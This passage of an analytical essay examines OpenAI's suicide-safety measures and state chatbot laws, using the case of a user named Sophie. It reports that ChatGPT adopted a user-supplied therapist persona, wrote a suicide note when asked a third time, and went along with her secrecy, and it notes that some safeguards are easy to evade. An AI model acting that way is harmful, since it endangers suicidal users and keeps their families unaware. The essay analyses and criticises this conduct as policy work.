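The routing works one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and that ChatGPT will say which model is active when asked. So a message about suicide may go to a reasoning model, and a question about dinner a minute later may go back to the usual one. Turley was responding to "strong reactions" from people who used GPT-4o, which some adults preferred for its warmer style. They complained that OpenAI was treating them like children and overriding, without a visible notice, a model they had chosen and often paid for. OpenAI could have avoided some of these complaints by displaying each switch on the screen, but letting users turn the router off would protect fewer people in a crisis.

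Two weeks later OpenAI announced different rules for teenagers and adults. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for users under 18. If one of them had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. It was building a system to estimate users' ages and would treat users as minors when in doubt. Altman promised no similar alerts for adults, and said the company's internal motto was "Treat our adult users like adults". He compared conversations with AI to those with a doctor, which the law protects. The comparison only partly supports his position, because a doctor may break confidentiality when a patient of any age is in serious danger.

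OpenAI introduced alerts to parents on 29 September. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how they work. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts, which either can do by sending an invitation that the other accepts. If an automated system detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. It shares only the information needed to protect the teenager. If the teenager unlinks the account, OpenAI tells the parent.

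OpenAI admitted that some alerts would be false and said it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent. That choice is defensible for teenagers, but the alerts cover only families who have linked their accounts. At launch, OpenAI was still working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave compliant answers in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the 15 August version. An automated grader scored each reply against OpenAI's own description of desired behavior. The test used more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI had picked because they were likely to go wrong, so both versions' compliance rates should be higher in ordinary use.

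In a separate comparison, clinicians rated 630 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is better evidence because the raters had clinical training, although OpenAI had recruited them. It is also more relevant to Sophie, who died six months before GPT-5 came out.

In May 2026, OpenAI turned to warning signs spread over a longer period. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can consult them in a later chat, so a request that looks harmless on its own may prompt a more careful reply. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

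OpenAI internally tested GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model, on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. Safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations, and by 50% in long single conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the gains are hard to interpret. If half of ChatGPT's responses had been safe before, a 39% improvement could mean that about 70% or 89% were safe afterward, depending on whether OpenAI meant a relative gain or percentage points.

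All of these tests grade ChatGPT's replies. None tracked whether users called a hotline, told a friend or survived, so the tests can't show how many deaths the changes prevented. A reply can also pass without helping the user. ChatGPT advised Sophie to seek help, which is close to what OpenAI trains its models to say, and a grader might well have approved that advice.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, extended third-party notification to adults. An adult user names one other adult in the ChatGPT settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.

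A small team of trained people then reviews the case. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short email, text message or app notification. It says self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

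The American Psychological Association advised OpenAI on the feature. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that choosing someone in advance can make it easier to reach out later. Consent also removes much of the fear Freedenthal described, because users know about the alerts and have chosen who will get them.

Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins suicide prevention specialist, called the feature "kind of a small step in the right direction". She told NPR, according to MPR News, that it is optional, easy to circumvent, and puts the responsibility back on the user. She also worried that users could feel worse if the person they chose did not accept the invitation.

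OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company leaves chat details and transcripts out of the notification to protect the user's privacy. But a contact who doesn't know that the user has a plan, or has named a date, may ask whether everything is all right and believe the user who says yes. OpenAI could let users decide in advance whether an alert may mention a plan. Raila said the feature had seen "good adoption", but OpenAI gave NPR no figures on how many people had signed up or how often it sent alerts.

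Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who interviewed Whiteside, had warned against relying on such assurances. He responded to OpenAI's promises of 4 August in *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), writing that he had "absolutely no trust" in Altman or the company as public benefactors. But he trusted them to protect their investment, so he argued that bad press and class action lawsuits could force them to make ChatGPT safer. His headline overstates the admission. In the passages he quotes, OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT had been too agreeable and had missed signs of delusion and dependency, but not that it had caused harm.

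OpenAI has since kept more of its promises than Frances might have expected. It launched parental controls within a month of announcing them, and Trusted Contact about eight months after raising the idea. But the list of safeguards it published with Trusted Contact does not include the therapist network. The timing fits Frances's view that pressure works, though OpenAI was already planning some of these changes before the Raines sued. His distrust is most justified where only OpenAI has the evidence, as with the missing figures on Trusted Contact, which outside researchers need to judge the feature.

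### How the changes would have applied to Sophie

OpenAI introduced all five of these measures after Sophie's death.

| Measure | Applies to a 29-year-old | Can alert another person |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis routing | Yes | No |
| Parental alerts | No | Yes |
| Retrained model | Yes | No |
| Safety summaries | Yes | No |
| Trusted Contact | Yes, if she signs up | Yes |

Crisis routing would probably have caught Sophie's early November message about her plan. A reasoning model might also have been less likely to follow the Harry prompt where it conflicted with safety rules. But most of her requests were ordinary. Her January request for the list that reassured her parents contained nothing that, on its own, would trigger a switch to another model.

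The retrained model might still have refused when Sophie asked for the suicide note a third time, and it might have responded better to her secrecy. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to encourage relationships with other people, and in one published sample reply, ChatGPT asks the user why talking to a chatbot feels easier. Whiteside thought ChatGPT should have explored that question with Sophie. But one sample doesn't show how often the model asks it, or whether it would ask while playing a therapist.

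Safety summaries would have been most useful in January, if the notes from November still existed. With those notes, ChatGPT might have asked what the list was for. OpenAI has not said how long it keeps such notes.

Trusted Contact is the only one of these measures that could have alerted Sophie's parents, and only if she had agreed to it. She was set on secrecy in November, so she would probably not have signed up then. The best chance of her signing up was after 14 December, when her parents knew she had been suicidal and she was living with them. They or her therapist could have asked her to name a contact as part of a safety plan, but none of them knew she was confiding in ChatGPT.

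## State laws and state lawsuits, from Illinois in 2025 to the end of 2026

OpenAI introduced those measures by choice, so it can withdraw them. Reiley wants legislators to set the rules because she doesn't expect AI companies to voluntarily do anything that would drive users away. Several states have passed chatbot laws since mid-2025, and at least ten states had sued OpenAI by the end of November 2026. The Illinois and California laws might have changed some of what ChatGPT wrote to Sophie, but neither requires a company to alert anyone about a suicidal adult.

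### Illinois bans AI therapy

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) in August 2025, the month Reiley's essay appeared, and it took effect immediately. The act forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through internet-based AI.

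Licensed clinicians may still use AI for scheduling, billing and routine messages, and for supporting work such as keeping therapy notes or finding outside resources for a client. If they record or transcribe a session and use AI for that supporting work, they must first tell the client in writing and get consent. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or produce treatment plans without their review and approval.

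Illinois therapists also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that could stop them from using software to flag suicidal intent in a client's messages.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not give patients or families a separate right to sue.

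John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, thinks such laws are largely futile. He told MedCity News that no company legally claims that its chatbot delivers therapy. Almost all of the companies' terms and conditions describe the product as a wellness tool or emotional support, so a law against AI therapy targets something they say they don't do. He concluded that such laws are impossible to enforce.

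That goes too far, because the Act covers services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health", whatever the company calls them. A company that advertises an AI therapist would be easy to pursue under the Act regardless of its terms, and one whose "wellness" app treats people's depression might be too.

Torous's objection is much stronger for ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that it provides a general-purpose chatbot and that the user, not the company, chose to use it for mental health treatment. The Act also exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. If a chatbot counts as self-help material, which is debatable, a disclaimer would help the company after all.

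Nevada passed a similar ban in June 2025, MedCity News reports, and Utah requires AI chatbots to disclose consistently that they are not human. Torous also doubts that regulators can police what people discuss with a freely available tool. California's law mostly avoids that problem by regulating how companies prepare for users who mention suicide.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. Most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

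The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes three kinds of product:

- bots that serve only for customer service, business operations, productivity, research or technical help
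- video game characters that can discuss only the game, and not mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response

This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it covers much more than products sold as companions. ChatGPT can hold a long personal conversation, and people don't use it only for work, so the law very probably covers it. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, named ChatGPT as an example. The California Broadband & Video Association, an industry group, has complained that the definition is too broad, according to a California State Assembly analysis of a later bill that borrowed it.

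A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses any of these, the protocol must refer the user to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. These rules protect users of any age. The company must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

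Other rules apply only to users the company knows are minors. The company must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. It must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, without identifying any user. The office will publish the data. The count won't show whether anyone called a hotline, and a high number could mean good detection, many distressed users or a chatbot that refers people too readily.

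Someone injured because a company broke the law can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 requires less than press accounts suggest. When a company detects suicidal ideation in a chat, the only specific step the law requires is the referral. The law doesn't require it to notify parents, police or anyone else. LAist reported that companies would have to monitor chats for suicidal ideation and take steps to prevent users from harming themselves. The monitoring part is fair, because a company can't make the referral without noticing the message.

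New York's companion chatbot law, S-3008C, came first, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243 as the first such law with protections tailored to minors. MedCity News reports that companion chatbots in New York must tell users at the start, and then at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. California guarantees repeated reminders only to known minors.

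New York's definition is narrower, which is presumably why the industry group prefers it. As enacted, it covers AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. OpenAI would have a better chance of arguing that ChatGPT falls outside this definition. New York also requires a protocol for suicidal ideation, which also ends in a referral to a crisis service.

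### Adam's Law

In 2025 Newsom declined to sign AB 1064, a stricter California bill on children and chatbots. In a message quoted by the California Legislature, he objected that it could effectively ban young people from using the technology, and he promised to work on another bill the following year. That bill became SB 1119, which its sponsors named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026).

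SB 1119's crisis rules take effect on 1 July 2027 and apply to users under 18. If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires it to do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child that it is doing so, unless notifying the parent would put the child at risk of serious harm. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988 or a similar helpline.

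*A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the law's authors, lists notice to a parent among the bill's requirements when self-harm is imminent, but a company can comply without giving that notice. The duty becomes firmer only after a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with its chatbot. It must then notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records would help families who, like Reiley's, learn about the conversations only afterward.

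Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from raising health or safety concerns with a professional or suitable adult, and from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device. A chatbot should therefore resist the Harry prompt if a 16-year-old pastes it in. An adult would benefit only if the company chose not to determine users' ages, because it would then have to give everyone the children's protections. OpenAI has little reason to choose that, since it already estimates ages.

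SB 243's rules for known minors may end six months before their replacements start. Adam's Law deletes the rules and sets no later date for the deletion, so under California's usual timetable they would end on 1 January 2027.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

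The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Altman personally of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe for teenagers although the free version did not check users' ages. It also says ChatGPT lacks basic controls for warning parents, but acknowledges that OpenAI introduced some in September 2025. Its main objection to those controls is that linking accounts is voluntary, which is a fair criticism.

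Florida's complaint relies mostly on second-hand evidence about suicide. It repeats the allegations Adam's parents made about his death. It also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as teenagers and obtained suicide notes written for a fictional 13-year-old. According to Radio Royal, OpenAI replied that minors need significant protection and that it had built safety for them into its products.

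Several states also subpoenaed OpenAI in June over user safety, and the company promised to respond "constructively", Fortune (2026) reported. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that ChatGPT promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it, that some of its safeguards are easy to get around, and that OpenAI knew of dangers through its own whistleblowers.

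In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answered that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections", but conceded that "no system can be perfect". It cited parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. In August it had also launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with tighter limits. Of these measures, only the break reminders would be of obvious use to a 29-year-old.

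Oregon filed a $2.035 billion lawsuit against OpenAI on 17 November, accusing the company of endangering children and lying to parents about safety (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Attorney General Dan Rayfield also wants OpenAI to adopt stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

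These cases depend largely on what OpenAI told the public. A state could win by proving that the company overstated ChatGPT's safety, without any court deciding whether OpenAI should have warned a user's family. OpenAI might then only have to advertise more carefully. Stronger safeguards would help users more, and a court order or settlement could require them, but the public arguments so far are mostly about children. The eight states also claim that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", and that claim could cover adults.

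### Reiley's call for regulation

Reiley has asked for laws but has not proposed a detailed one. She told Hepburn that legislators need to work out "in a very granular way" what would keep people safe, and that they have to settle hard questions about privacy first. She also rejected the idea that a disclaimer should protect a company. She said that many consumer products have hurt people who used them for something other than their stated purpose, and that legislation and lawsuits have followed. Her argument is a good reply to Torous, though it supports product safety rules better than a ban on unlicensed therapy.

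She does not think a blanket ban on chatbots for under-18s would work. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with a similar ban in October 2025, WKBW reported. The bill would also have required chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. Sophie was an adult and knew that Harry was software, so neither part would have helped her much.

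Reiley told NPR that she had been in "lots of meetings" where people said a sandwich in New York City is more regulated than a chatbot. She called the comparison perhaps a little hyperbolic but apt. MPR News doesn't report who attended, so it is unclear how much contact she has had with lawmakers. The Raines' contact is better documented. Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and Padilla's office says the legislators who wrote Adam's Law worked with families. Such contact may partly explain why the strictest new rules protect teenagers.

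### Whether the laws would have covered Sophie

Sophie lived in Ithaca, New York, and died before any of these laws took effect, so a useful test is how they would apply to an adult in Illinois or California who gave ChatGPT the same prompt today.

In Illinois, the regulator would have to show that OpenAI itself provided or offered therapy. The best evidence would be the log, in which ChatGPT introduced itself as Sophie's personal therapist and gave her mental health advice for months. OpenAI would answer that Sophie assigned it that role and that it tells users ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care. The outcome is uncertain, but OpenAI probably has the stronger case. If the regulator won, ChatGPT would have to stop acting as a therapist, which is also the first thing Whiteside wants from a chatbot. But Sophie could still have talked to it without the persona, and the Act doesn't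 specify what it should do when a user announces a plan to die.

California's law is much more likely to apply. OpenAI would have needed a published suicide protocol, and ChatGPT would have had to refer Sophie to a crisis service when she described her plan. It did recommend 988 to her at some point, so the law might have required little more than she already got. The suicide note is a bigger problem for OpenAI, because a protocol for preventing suicide content ought to stop a chatbot from writing such a note. But the law requires a company to maintain a protocol, and OpenAI could say that it had one, which worked twice and then failed. To sue, her parents would have had to prove that a violation caused them an injury.

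Neither law would have led anyone to call her parents or her therapist. From July 2027, California's Office of Suicide Prevention will receive an annual total of California users' referrals to 988, without their names.
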